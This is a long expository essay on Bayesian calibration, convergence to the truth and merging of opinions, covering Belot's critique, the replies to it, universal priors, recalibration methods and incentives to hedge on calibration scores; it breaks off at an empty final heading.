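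Convergence to the truth and calibration can each occur without the other. In a town where it rains on 80 percent of days, the newcomer correctly becomes practically certain that it rains on more than half of them, but his forecasts stay at 0.6 and he is miscalibrated forever. Someone who is sure that rain is as random as a fair coin toss, and who lives where wet and dry days strictly alternate, forecasts 0.5 every day and passes the high-low test, but he never comes to believe that the weather follows a cycle.

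Belot's main example concerns whether a sequence has a property that no finite record can establish or exclude, such as being periodic, meaning that one block of days repeats forever from the start. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, illustrates the difficulty with a prior that gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to periodic weather, with short cycles much more probable than long ones. After wet, dry, wet, dry, the probability of periodic weather is 53 percent. A dry fifth day breaks the cycle, and the probability drops to 6 percent. If the next five days repeat the first five exactly, it rises to just over 50 percent, and another break would lower it again.

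Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if every record has some continuation that takes the hypothesis's probability to one half or more and another that takes it below. For any open-minded prior, some sequence keeps the probability moving back and forth across one half forever, and Player 2 can force this in the same kind of game. So on a typical sequence an open-minded Bayesian never settles on either side of one half, although he began with probability one that he would end up on the right side.

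Belot objects that this confidence doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. If a coin has an unknown bias, a Bayesian whose prior gives some weight to every range of biases will almost certainly converge on the true bias, whatever it is. The Bayesian is certain of success there and equally certain in the periodicity problem. Someone who compares several priors, sees that each fails on a great many sequences, and picks the one he likes best might still think that the actual sequence could be one on which it fails. Belot complains that Bayesianism makes it incoherent to adopt the prior and keep this doubt, "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty."

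One could answer that we may dismiss the sequences on which a prior fails, just as we may dismiss the skeptic's scenario in which all of life is a dream. Belot finds this implausible because observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis about the sequence. The example of alternating weather supports his view, since nobody would call such weather a skeptical fantasy.

A Bayesian could also give up open-minded priors for such questions. Belot considers a physical system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic with a very complicated cycle, and asks why rationality should require that some finite record would settle the matter for good. He adds that this response does not work for calibration, because every prior, open-minded or not, is miscalibrated on typical sequences. Convergence depends much more on the question than calibration does. *Pride and Probability*, a paper forthcoming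 in *Philosophy of Science*, identifies several classes of problems for which convergence is typical, and shows that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it is not.

Belot criticizes the view that rationality consists in having coherent probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule. He exempts working statisticians, because long-run calibration has little to do with the practical questions they face.

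### Whether typicality should count

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, replied that the topological standard is itself immodest. Someone who believes a coin is fair gives probability one to the set of sequences in which the frequency of heads approaches one half, but this set is meager. In the game, Player 2 can add tails until the frequency of heads is below 1 percent, and on her next turn add heads until it is above 99 percent. If she pushes closer to 0 and 1 every time, the frequency swings between them forever. By the topological standard, a typical sequence behaves this way.

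Cisewski and colleagues attribute two requirements to Belot. The first is never to give probability one to a meager set. Dawid's forecaster violates it, and so does everyone else who thinks the order of the days makes no difference, because they are all certain that the frequency of rain will settle. A theorem that Belot cites implies that every countably additive prior gives probability one to some meager set. The second requirement is to give every meager set probability zero. Anyone who obeyed it would have to be certain from the start that the frequency of rain will swing from one extreme to the other forever, and no record could change his mind, which is a much stranger certainty than the one Belot complains about. Cisewski and colleagues would instead judge a person's modesty by whether shared evidence would bring him into agreement with people who started from different opinions.

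Simon Huttegger questioned the assumption behind both requirements. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) write in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that one can follow him in denying that topology is relevant to rational belief. The game gives some reason to agree, because it takes into account whether a record can be continued in a certain way but ignores how probable the continuation is. For example, Player 2 may add a million days that nobody would expect to see.

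Of all the possible weather records for 1,000 days, only about one in 700 has a frequency of rain more than five percentage points away from one half. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is therefore close to calibrated on nearly all of them, even though he is miscalibrated on a typical infinite sequence, in the topological sense of typical. But this count is no more neutral than a prior, because counting every record once is the same as believing in a fair coin. A forecaster who always says 0.4 would be miscalibrated on nearly all of the same records. Topology was attractive because it didn't require such a choice, but its results have no connection to what anyone should expect.

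Nielsen and Stewart defend Belot differently, arguing that Cisewski and colleagues, like several other critics, answered a stronger charge than he made. Belot complained that Bayesianism forbids a modest opinion, so he needs only the premise that such an opinion is sometimes permissible. Nielsen and Stewart compare this with de Finetti's case against countable additivity. De Finetti claimed only that a reasonable person may believe in a fair lottery over the whole numbers, not that everyone must. Similarly, one person may believe in a fair coin and be certain that the frequency of heads will settle, but someone else should be allowed to give a positive probability to failing on a typical set of sequences, which countable additivity rules out.

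This version is better, and it requires less than Dawid did. It only requires that the forecaster be allowed to give miscalibration a positive probability, whereas Cromwell's rule required him to do so. It also has little need for topology. Nielsen and Stewart admit that Belot's side still has to explain when confidence should follow typicality. Doubting one's calibration seems reasonable without that explanation, because well-informed people are often badly calibrated and Oakes showed that no prior is immune to miscalibration. Changing the theory to allow this doubt means giving up either the single distribution or countable additivity.

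### Sets of probabilities

Weatherson represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. He updates each by Bayes' rule, and counts the person as more confident in one thing than another only if every distribution in the set agrees. Suppose each distribution mixes the hypothesis that the weather behaves like a fair coin with hypotheses that it is periodic, and the weight on each cycle can be arbitrarily small. If every day is dry, each distribution eventually gives a high probability to periodic weather. But on any given day some distributions still give it a probability below one half, so the person never counts as more confident that the weather is periodic than that it isn't.

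Every member can then give probability one to its own success and a positive probability to the failure of the set. Weatherson compares the set to a parliament, which can have powers that no single legislator should claim. He constructs a set that is open-minded about periodicity and whose members all give a probability of at least one half to the set's failure. His argument depends on treating the members like legislators. If they are instead advisers and the person hasn't yet chosen among them, every adviser is overconfident, and Weatherson agrees that a reasonable person should listen to none of them.

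His construction shows that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible, and he claims no more for it. He concedes that no rational person would hold these particular beliefs, and that they are modest about only one question. The modesty also disappears once the record has repeated some block twice and begun it a third time, because all the members of the set then agree, leaving a single overconfident distribution.

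A similar set would permit doubt about calibration, which Weatherson doesn't discuss. Suppose a forecaster refuses to weigh the newcomer's two climates against each other, and announces 0.4 every day because he has to say something. One member of his set gives probability 1 to rain on 20 percent of days, and the other gives probability 1 to rain on 60 percent, so both give probability 1 to his forecasts being off by 20 points. He has become modest about his calibration by announcing a number that neither member would forecast. If he weighed the two climates and updated by Bayes' rule, he would forecast better and be certain of his calibration again.

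### Giving up countable additivity

The philosopher Adam Elga answered Belot in 2016 by dropping countable additivity, which Doob's and Dawid's theorems both need. His example resembles that of the two-headed coin that someone is sure to swap in eventually. A forecaster thinks it equally likely that a coin lands heads 10 percent of the time and will one day switch to 90 percent, or that it starts at 90 percent and will switch to 10. As with the two-headed coin, the forecaster gives probability zero to a switch at any particular toss. If about 10 percent of the tosses so far have landed heads, he becomes nearly certain that the long-run frequency will be 90 percent. After the switch, once he has seen enough heads, he becomes nearly certain that it will be 10 percent, when it will in fact be 90. If the coin starts at 90 percent instead, he also ends up nearly certain of the wrong answer. Elga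 concludes that the forecaster can foresee this and be humble about it.

Cisewski and colleagues dispute that the forecaster is humble. At every toss he is certain that the switch still lies ahead, and therefore that his current opinion is on the right track. He could notice his failure only by considering a record that runs past the switch, but he gives probability zero to the switch having already happened.

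The example also does not support doubts about calibration. Long after the switch, the forecaster says 0.9 and the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, so he is perfectly calibrated even though he is wrong about the limit. Cisewski and colleagues offer a variant in which the coin is fair until the switch and lands heads either 10 or 90 percent of the time afterward. This forecaster says 0.5 forever and never learns which it will be. They accept that he fails to converge, but consider his beliefs unreasonable because he knows in advance that no evidence will help him. He is also certain to be miscalibrated by 40 percentage points.

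Nielsen and Stewart show that for any ordinary prior there is a finitely additive one that agrees with it on the probability of every finite record and gives probability one to every typical property. The two priors therefore lead to the same forecast every day. But miscalibration is typical, so a forecaster with the second prior is certain that he will be miscalibrated, while a forecaster with the first is certain that he won't be.

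Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object to calling this kind of belief modest. They examine another construction of Nielsen and Stewart's, which mixes an ordinary prior with a finitely additive part, say with equal weights. The finitely additive part gives probability one to the frequency of rain swinging between the extremes forever, and also to particular weather on each day. The first time the weather differs, that part's weight falls to zero. From then on the forecaster gives probability zero to the swings, even if they are what happens. Gong and colleagues point out that he cannot tell being certain of a falsehood from being certain of a truth, so he will make the same decisions in both cases, and his initial doubt will never affect what he does.

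Doubts about calibration are just as idle. The forecaster who is certain of long-run miscalibration assigns every finite record the same probability as the one who is certain of long-run calibration. By Hoeffding's inequality, both give a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹ that their average forecast will differ from the observed frequency by five percentage points or more over the next 10,000 days. Giving up countable additivity therefore lets a forecaster doubt his calibration only over an infinite sequence of days, which nobody can observe.

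## How long a biased prior keeps its influence

A coherent forecaster never concludes that his own forecasts are biased, but updating on outcomes can still remove the bias. How long this takes depends on how much prior probability he assigned to the truth. If he assigned none, the bias may last forever.

Suppose a forecaster moves from a desert to a town where it rains on half of all days, independently. His prior for the rate of rain is a Beta(1,9) distribution. A forecaster with a Beta(a,b) prior who has seen r wet days out of n forecasts (a + r)/(a + b + n), as if he had started with a record of a wet days and b dry ones. Dawid's forecaster, who thinks every rate equally likely, has a Beta(1,1) prior. The forecaster from the desert starts at 0.1. If half of the days he sees are wet, he forecasts 0.30 after 10 days, 0.46 after 100 and 0.50 after 1,000. The gap between his forecast and the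 true rate is then 4/(n + 10), which halves in the first ten days.

The forecaster never has to admit a mistake as he updates. He gave a 2 percent chance to five or more wet days in the first ten. When this happens, he concludes that the town is wetter than he had reason to expect, but he still thinks 0.1 was the right forecast for the first day.

A more confident prior keeps its influence longer. Beta(100,900) also starts at 0.1, but it counts as 1,000 imaginary days instead of 10, so the forecast takes a hundred times as long to move the same distance. It reaches 0.30 after 1,000 days and 0.46 after 10,000 days, or more than 27 years.

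The forecaster in the warm valleys, whose prior for the temperature difference is centered 1 degree too low, gives an estimate that is too low by 1/(n + 1) degrees on average after n readings. After 99 readings that is 0.01 degrees. The random error in his estimate is still about 0.1 degrees, because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With a moderate amount of data, the bias from the prior is therefore small compared with the random error, at least for a single town.

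None of this helps the newcomer, whose prior left out the true rate and whose forecast stays at 0.6.

### A limit on the total loss

The weight that a prior gives to the truth sets a general bound on how much the rest of the prior can add to a forecaster's loss. The bound uses the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of a 0.9 chance of rain has a loss of 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it doesn't. The forecaster's excess loss is his total loss minus that of someone who announces the true chance every day.

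If a forecaster's prior gives weight w to the process that produces the weather, his excess loss over any number of days is at most ln(1/w).

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the short proof. Let Q be the forecaster's initial probability for the whole record that occurred, and P the record's probability under the true process.

1. By the multiplication law, Q is the product of the probabilities he gave to each day's weather in turn. His total loss is therefore −ln Q. In the same way, the total loss of someone who knows the true process is −ln P.
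2. His excess loss is the difference, ln(P/Q).
3. Q is a weighted average of the probabilities that all his hypotheses give to the record. The true one contributes w × P and the others can't contribute less than zero, so Q is at least w × P.
4. P/Q is therefore at most 1/w, and the excess loss is at most ln(1/w).

For a weight of 1/1000 the limit is about 6.9. If the newcomer's town has the wet climate, to which he gave a weight of one half, his excess loss is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The proof doesn't assume that the hypothesis is true, so the bound holds on every record and against every hypothesis in the prior. In the town with 80 percent rain, the newcomer's loss is never more than 0.69 above that of someone who always forecasts 0.6, although both do badly.

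The bound also limits how often a forecaster can be far off. Under the true process, his expected excess loss on any day is at least twice the squared gap between his forecast and the true chance. If his prior gives the true process a weight of 1/1000, the expected sum of the squared gaps is at most about 3.45, however many days he forecasts. The expected number of days on which he is off by 30 percentage points or more is at most about 38, and by 10 points or more, at most about 345.

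The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, and they are often concentrated at the start. Suppose it rains every day, and a forecaster gives a prior weight of 1/1000 to daily rain and 999/1000 to a 50% chance of rain each day. He forecasts 0.52 after five wet days, 0.75 after ten and 0.9995 after twenty. His total log loss can't exceed 6.9, and 6.2 of it comes in the first ten days. Smaller errors can persist for much longer. If the rate of rain is 0.6 and he gave 999/1000 to a rate of 0.5 and 1/1000 to the true rate, the two rates become equally probable after about 340 days on average, and for most of that time his forecasts are almost 10 percentage points too low.

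A biased prior can also cause errors late. Suppose the prior gives probability 999/1000 to the hypothesis that it will rain on 60 percent of days for ten years and on 20 percent after that, and 1/1000 to the truth, which is 60 percent forever. The two hypotheses agree for ten years, so the weather in those years is no evidence for one over the other. The forecaster correctly forecasts 60 percent for ten years, then forecasts about 20 percent for two or three weeks.

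A Beta prior spreads its weight over a continuum of rates and gives zero to each exact one, so ln(1/w) is infinite. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives the corresponding result for this case. The excess loss now grows without limit, but only like half the logarithm of the number of days for each unknown quantity. The prior's density at the true value adds a fixed amount. For records in which exactly half of the days are wet, the excess losses are:

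| Days | Beta(1,9) | Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

Both forecasters keep incurring loss because they don't know the rate. The difference between the columns is the additional loss caused by the biased prior. It never exceeds 3.35, and the man from the desert incurs more than half of it in the first ten days.

### Merging of opinions

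David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who start from different priors must often expect to end up in agreement. Suppose two forecasters see the same outcomes, and the second gives a positive probability to every event to which the first does. The first is then certain that, as outcomes accumulate, the second's probabilities for all future events will become arbitrarily close to his own. If the condition holds in both directions, both are certain of this. If the first forecaster's probabilities are those of the true process, the second's will converge to the truth with probability one. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the condition informally as requiring that the agents be rational "and not too opinionated."

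The proof uses the ratio of the first forecaster's probability for the record so far to the second's. This ratio is a martingale under the second forecaster's probabilities. Under the condition, the first forecaster is certain that it will converge to a positive, finite number. Each day's weather multiplies it by the first forecaster's probability for that weather divided by the second's, so it can't converge if they keep disagreeing by a noticeable amount. The rest of the proof extends their eventual agreement from the next day to the whole future.

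The condition is strict because it covers events that take infinitely long to settle. Suppose it rains every day in some town. After 1,000 wet days, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of 0.999 to rain the next day, but only 0.5 to rain on all of the next 1,001 days. He always gives zero probability to rain on every day forever, although that is what happens. Hutter shows that if the forecaster instead gives half of his prior weight to a rate of exactly 1, then after n wet days his probability that it will rain forever is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

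The same thing happens at any other rate. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time and two observers with the priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1). Their first forecasts are 78 percentage points apart, and after 600 tosses they differ by about one point. At that stage, the observers still give probabilities 23 points apart to some events about the infinite future. They will eventually agree about those events too, but neither will ever give them their true probabilities, because both priors give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

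Few people need to forecast the infinite future. In 1994 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer defined weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next outcome or the next few. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning agents, points out that a forecaster who starts out thinking every rate equally likely merges weakly with every process in which the days are independent and the rate is constant. No forecaster can merge with all of these processes in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins.

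Weak merging is enough for calibration. Dawid's theorem applies to any distribution, including the true one, so someone who announced the true chances would be calibrated with probability one under the true distribution. Forecasts that converge to the true chances are therefore calibrated too.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that Blackwell and Dubins's condition is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version of the merging result that doesn't assume a true process. If two forecasters each announce probabilities for the whole future at every step, either their forecasts will converge or events will discredit at least one of them. For example, if one is certain of a rate of 0.30 and the other is certain of 0.75, their forecasts will never converge, so at least one will be discredited.

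The phrase "with probability one" does not specify which records are the exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, answer this for forecasters whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They require the second forecaster's expected excess loss to be finite, which a positive weight on the truth guarantees. They use the total divergence between the two forecasters' next-day probabilities to characterize the records that are random for the true process, roughly those that pass every test for patterns that a computer could run. The guarantee therefore covers any record without a computable pattern that has probability zero under the true process.

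### Weather that the prior leaves out

All of this assumes that the prior gives some probability to the truth, or to something close to it. The forecaster who thinks every rate equally likely uses Laplace's rule, (r + 1)/(n + 2), which treats days as independent. In the town where each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8, his ordinary calibration curve becomes perfect as data accumulate, but his forecasts stay 30 percentage points from the true probability every day.

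Dawid used weather of this kind to show that the ordinary calibration curve is a weak test of a model. If the frequency of rain settles at any value, forecasts by Laplace's rule settle there too. Nearly all of them then fall at one point on the diagonal, so the forecaster passes the test. He would fail only in very strange weather, so passing is poor evidence that days are independent. Dawid suggested testing only the days after a wet day, which would reveal the dependence.

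The logarithmic loss shows the fault without anyone having to choose which days to check. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule loses about 0.19 more per day than one who knows about the persistence. After 100 typical days his excess loss is about 21, and it grows in proportion to the number of days.

He could have protected himself by giving a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that each day repeats the last with probability 0.8. The weight on that hypothesis would typically have caught up with the weight on Laplace's rule after about a month, and his total loss could never have been more than 6.9 above that of someone who knew the truth. If the days had turned out to be independent, the precaution would have raised his total loss by at most 0.001.

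He could also use Laplace's rule twice, once for days after rain and once for days after dry weather. This lets him learn any degree of persistence, and in the town where persistence is 0.8, his excess loss after 100 typical days is about 4 instead of 21. If the days are independent, his loss over the same period is about 1.4 higher than with the simple rule, because he has to estimate two rates instead of one. He would still miss a pattern that depends on the last two days or on the season.

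### Whether a universal prior escapes the problem

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every pattern a computer could produce. There are infinitely many computer programs, but they can be listed, so each can have a positive weight without the total exceeding one. In the version that Hutter defends, a process whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −K. The excess loss is then at most K × ln 2, or about 69 for a program of 100 bits. Persistent weather and seasons have short programs, and Hutter notes that the prior also covers all of today's valid theories of physics.

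No computer program can calculate the universal forecasts, though. Hilary Putnam gave the argument in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose a program did calculate them. Another program could run it and, like Belot's adversary, produce each day whichever weather the first program had given a probability of at most one half. The forecaster loses at least 0.69 on every day of this sequence, so his total loss eventually exceeds any limit. But a program produced the sequence, so his loss on it should have a limit, which is a contradiction.

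Leonid Levin made the proposal more precise around 1970 by widening the class of processes, so that a program can at least approach the probability of each record from below, getting steadily closer. A forecast, however, is a ratio of two such probabilities. As Sterkenburg explains, a program can approach the ratio in the long run, but its next approximation may be worse than its last. Someone must also decide when to stop calculating and announce a number. If a program makes that decision, Putnam's argument applies to the result, and if no program can make it, the method is unusable.

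The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer and its programming language, because a process that has a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Switching computers changes the length of each shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the two computers and has no upper limit. Hutter considers 100 bits reasonable. An extra 100 bits would allow an extra loss of 69, about as much as the forecaster who uses Laplace's rule loses in a year of persistent weather. Hutter concedes that predictions from short records "can be arbitrary," but says the forecaster should put existing scientific knowledge in front of the record, which makes the record long.

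That answer helps, but it again requires a judgment about what to count as knowledge and how to write it down. In an earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg explained that choosing a computer corresponds exactly to choosing prior weights over the processes that programs can approximate. A universal prior can therefore be biased toward dry towns, like any other prior. Its advantage is that the total loss from the bias is finite whenever a program could have produced the weather.

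The weather might also not be generated by any program. Commenting on Dawid's work, Schervish wrote that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians." Hutter replies that the universal forecaster's total loss exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most a constant, whatever produces the weather. This guarantee is strong but only relative to computable forecasters, so if they all do badly, the universal forecaster may too.

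Defenders of the universal prior often call it a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates some universal prior if the computer is chosen suitably, so approximating one is no reason to prefer a method. Each approximation also loses the property that made the prior universal. In his view, the advice to approximate it amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. That would still help a forecaster using Laplace's rule, since putting a thousandth of his prior weight on persistence would have been enough to detect it, but he would still have to decide which hypotheses to add.

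## Checking and correcting forecasts from outside

A forecaster can't put every pattern into his prior, so his forecasts may have faults that updating will never remove. Someone else can still find them. If she notices that it rains on 80 percent of the days for which he says 0.6, she can read his 0.6 as 0.8. She isn't contradicting herself, because 0.6 was never her own probability. Dawid wanted forecasters to treat their own distributions the same way, using them while they work, testing them, and replacing them when they fail.

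### Testing the whole model

George Box gave this procedure a mathematical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). By the multiplication law, a Bayesian's joint probability for the data and the unknown quantities has two factors:

P(data, unknowns) = P(data) × P(unknowns | data)

The first factor is the probability the model assigned to the data before they were observed, and Box used it to criticize the model. The second is the posterior, which is used for estimation.

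The newcomer's case shows why both are needed. After 80 wet days in 100, his posterior odds on the wet climate are more than 10³² to 1, but his model gave a probability of only about one in 120,000 to 80 or more wet days. The posterior shows only that the wet climate explains the record far better than the dry one. The first factor shows that neither explains it well. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, concluded that a posterior is appropriate only after checks of this sort have failed to discredit the model. Box (1982) counted factory quality control as model criticism too, since inspectors keep checking whether the model of a properly working process still fits.

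Whether a check reveals an error depends on what it counts. In the town where each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8, suppose a forecaster treats the days as independent. Counting wet days usually won't reveal his mistake, but counting changes between wet and dry will, because there are about 20 in 100 days and he would expect about 50, give or take 5. Somebody has to think of counting the changes, just as somebody has to think of a hypothesis before it can go into a prior. But a check requires less than a prior does, because it needs no alternative model. The same count would also reveal his mistake if the weather alternated every day.

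### Two forecasters who pass every test

Suppose two forecasters use methods that a computer could follow, and both are calibrated on the same sequence of weather under every computable selection rule. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that the difference between their forecasts must then shrink to zero.

To prove this, suppose the first forecaster's probability of rain were at least 5 points above the second's on infinitely many days. A computer can calculate both forecasts before the weather arrives, so a selection rule can pick out exactly those days. Both forecasters are calibrated on them, so their average forecasts must approach the same frequency of rain. That is impossible, because the first average stays at least 5 points above the second. The same argument works for any other gap and with the forecasters swapped.

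Dawid proposed treating the values on which such forecasters agree as the correct, objective forecasts for that sequence. This gives the charge of bias a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. The newcomer is biased because he keeps forecasting 0.6, while the forecasts of anyone who passed all the tests would approach 0.8. The theorem doesn't assume that a true process generates the weather, and forecasters who agree on this sequence may disagree completely about sequences that didn't happen.

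It has serious limits, though, most of which Dawid pointed out himself. It concerns an infinite sequence, so two forecasters who will eventually agree can differ by any amount for the first thousand years. In his 2004 paper, Dawid added that no test of the kind he favored could refute a probability for one particular day, unless that probability is 0 or 1. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the first toss of a coin and 0.5 afterward will get the same test result as one that always gives 0.5. He didn't mind, since the two make the same forecasts from the second toss on.

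No program can work out the agreed values for every sequence, even with unlimited data. The sequences that Schervish described have no agreed values, because every computable forecaster fails on them.

The values also depend on what the forecasters know. In the town where the wind matters, a forecaster without a weather vane says 0.4 every day, and one with a weather vane says 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the wind. Each can pass every test that uses only his own information, although their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points every day. Dawid saw no contradiction in believing both that sufficiently detailed information would determine the weather completely and that 0.4 is the right forecast for someone who lacks it.

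### How recalibration works

The simplest repair after a failed calibration test is to transform the forecaster's probabilities without changing the method that produces them. David Cox suggested this in 1958.

1. *Read the curve.* When he said 0.9, it rained on 148 of the 200 days, or 74 percent. When he said 0.1, it rained on 26 percent. His forecasts are too extreme at both ends.
2. *Fit a correction.* We could replace each forecast with the frequency that followed it, but a smooth formula needs less data and covers forecasts he has never made before. A common one takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a number a and adds a number b. A forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme needs an a below 1, and one who predicts rain too often needs a negative b. Here the best fit is very close to a = 0.5 and b = 0, which amounts to taking the square root of the odds. A forecast of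 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75.
3. *Apply it to new forecasts.* The last column gives the outcomes of another 500 forecasts, which played no part in the fitting.

| Original forecast | Wet days in the past record | Corrected forecast | Wet days after new forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 of 200 | 0.25 | 27 of 100 |
| 0.2 | 64 of 200 | 0.33 | 31 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 of 200 | 0.50 | 52 of 100 |
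| 0.8 | 136 of 200 | 0.67 | 65 of 100 |
| 0.9 | 148 of 200 | 0.75 | 76 of 100 |

On the new days, the original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.231 and the corrected ones 0.214. If he forecasts 0.95 for the first time, the formula changes it to 0.81.

All of the improvement comes from the calibration term. The correction assigns new probabilities to the same five groups of days, so it can't separate wet days from dry ones any better than the forecaster did.

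### Does the correction come too late?

Schervish proved in the 1980s that correcting a forecaster also leads to better decisions. For example, a market trader who can cover her stall for 7 dollars, and would otherwise lose 10 dollars if it rained, should cover it when the probability of rain is above 0.7. If she relies on the newcomer's forecast of 0.6, she leaves the stall uncovered and loses 8 dollars a day on average. Correcting his forecast to 0.8 leads her to cover it for 7 dollars.

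The corrected forecast is the actual frequency of rain on all the days when the forecaster announced the same number, so it leads to whichever action had the smaller total loss over those days. The original forecast leads to the same action or to one with at least as large a loss. The correction therefore never does worse over the whole record, whatever the losses are.

Seidenfeld objected that Schervish's theorem relies on the frequencies of the complete record, which nobody knows until the decisions are over. After 100 days, a trader knows how often it rained on those days, but she needs to know how often it will rain on the next 100.

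His objection is right about the theorem, but it matters less in practice, because she can correct each forecast using only the days before it. Whenever the newcomer says 0.6, she replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days for which he said 0.6. After n such days, the total squared error of this running average exceeds that of the final frequency by at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, whatever the weather. For 1,000 days that is about 7.5, or 0.0075 per day. The newcomer's miscalibration adds 0.04 per day to his Brier score, so using the running average gives up less than a fifth of the improvement that the final frequency would bring. With eleven forecast values, the trader could incur this extra error up to eleven times, once for each value.

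*Calibeating* is named for beating a forecaster's score by the amount of his calibration error. It shows that a randomized procedure can do this to several forecasters at once while being calibrated itself. However, the Brier score corresponds to only some decision problems. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) considers all bounded proper scoring rules, where a rule is proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score. It shows that a method may beat a forecaster by the required amount under the Brier score but not under the others, and gives a method that works for all of them.

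Recalibration also takes many forecasts. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that the best possible method needs on the order of 1/ε³ forecasts to bring the calibration error down to ε while adding no more than ε² to the original forecaster's loss. For an error of 5 percentage points, that means 8,000 forecasts, up to a constant factor.

A correction fitted in advance is harder to get right, because it works only if the forecaster's errors stay the same. Suppose the forecaster in the table studies his own curve and starts saying 0.75 where he used to say 0.9. Anyone who still applies the old correction will then turn his 0.75 into 0.63.

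Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, argues that one can check objectively how well a method was calibrated in the past, but that expecting the same in the future is always a judgment. His example is a Scottish trial of a clot-dissolving drug in 311 heart attack patients, which reported in 1992 that the drug cut deaths by 49 percent. Pocock and Spiegelhalter doubted that later trials would show such a large effect, because similar drugs had done much less. They put those earlier results into their prior and predicted that later studies would settle on a reduction of about 27 percent. In 2000 a careful review of this drug and two others found a reduction of 17 percent, so their prediction was too high but much closer than the trial's figure.

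### Better numbers, worse pupils

Recalibration can also make probabilities more accurate without helping the people who see them. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer each time. Then they practiced with the predictions of a neural network that was right about 94 percent of the time. Finally, they judged 120 new cells without feedback or the network.

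The network's original probabilities were underconfident because the researchers had trained it on human judgments. One group saw these probabilities, a second saw recalibrated versions, most of which were nearly certain, and a third saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast."

Only the first group, which had seen the cautious probabilities, became better calibrated. Its calibration term fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' terms stayed the same. All three groups began with forecasts that were far too extreme. The number a in the correction formula, which is 1 for someone who needs no correction, was below 0.3 in every group. It rose to 0.55 in the first group and hardly changed in the others.

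The network's confidence matched its accuracy, but the novices were right only about 70 percent of the time, so copying a well-calibrated expert's certainty would have kept them overconfident. The first group seems to have learned mainly to give less extreme answers, since its ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than that of the others. The experiment tested people after they had lost access to the network, so it does not show that uncorrected probabilities are better when a doctor can still use it.

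### Hedging

A calibration score can give a forecaster a reason to hedge, which means announcing a probability he doesn't believe in order to improve his record. Suppose it has rained on 47 of the 100 days for which he said 50 percent, and he is now sure that it will rain tomorrow. If he says 100 percent and is right, his record at 50 percent stays 3 wet days short. If he says 50 percent and it rains, the shortfall drops to 2.5. After he does this on six such days, the record stands at 53 wet days in 106, and he looks perfectly calibrated, although he has hidden six forecasts that were certain and correct. Seidenfeld concluded that a calibration score gives forecasters an incentive to hedge over a short run.

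Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can be tempted to misreport them to look better calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equal blocks of days, say 100 days each. In the first block, rain is like a fair coin toss each day, in the second it never rains, and in the third it always does. An honest forecaster says 0.5, then 0, then 1. His only calibration error comes from chance in the first block, where the number of wet days is typically about 4 away from the expected 50. A strategic forecaster can cancel that error. If 54 of the first 100 days were wet, he keeps saying 0.5 for the first eight days of the second block, although he knows they will be dry. It has then rained on 54 of the 108 days for which he said 0.5, which is exactly half.

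A forecaster who knows less can also get a better calibration score. If the true chances differ from day to day and a forecaster announces each one exactly, he may never use the same number twice. Each forecast is then a group of its own, with a frequency of 0 or 1. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. The honest forecaster's average error is at least one third, however long the record, while the error of someone who always says 0.5 shrinks toward zero. Sorting similar forecasts into the same group reduces the problem but does not remove it. Under every calibration measure known before the one in that paper, a forecaster who replaces all his forecasts with their average never gets a larger error, whatever the outcomes.

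### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

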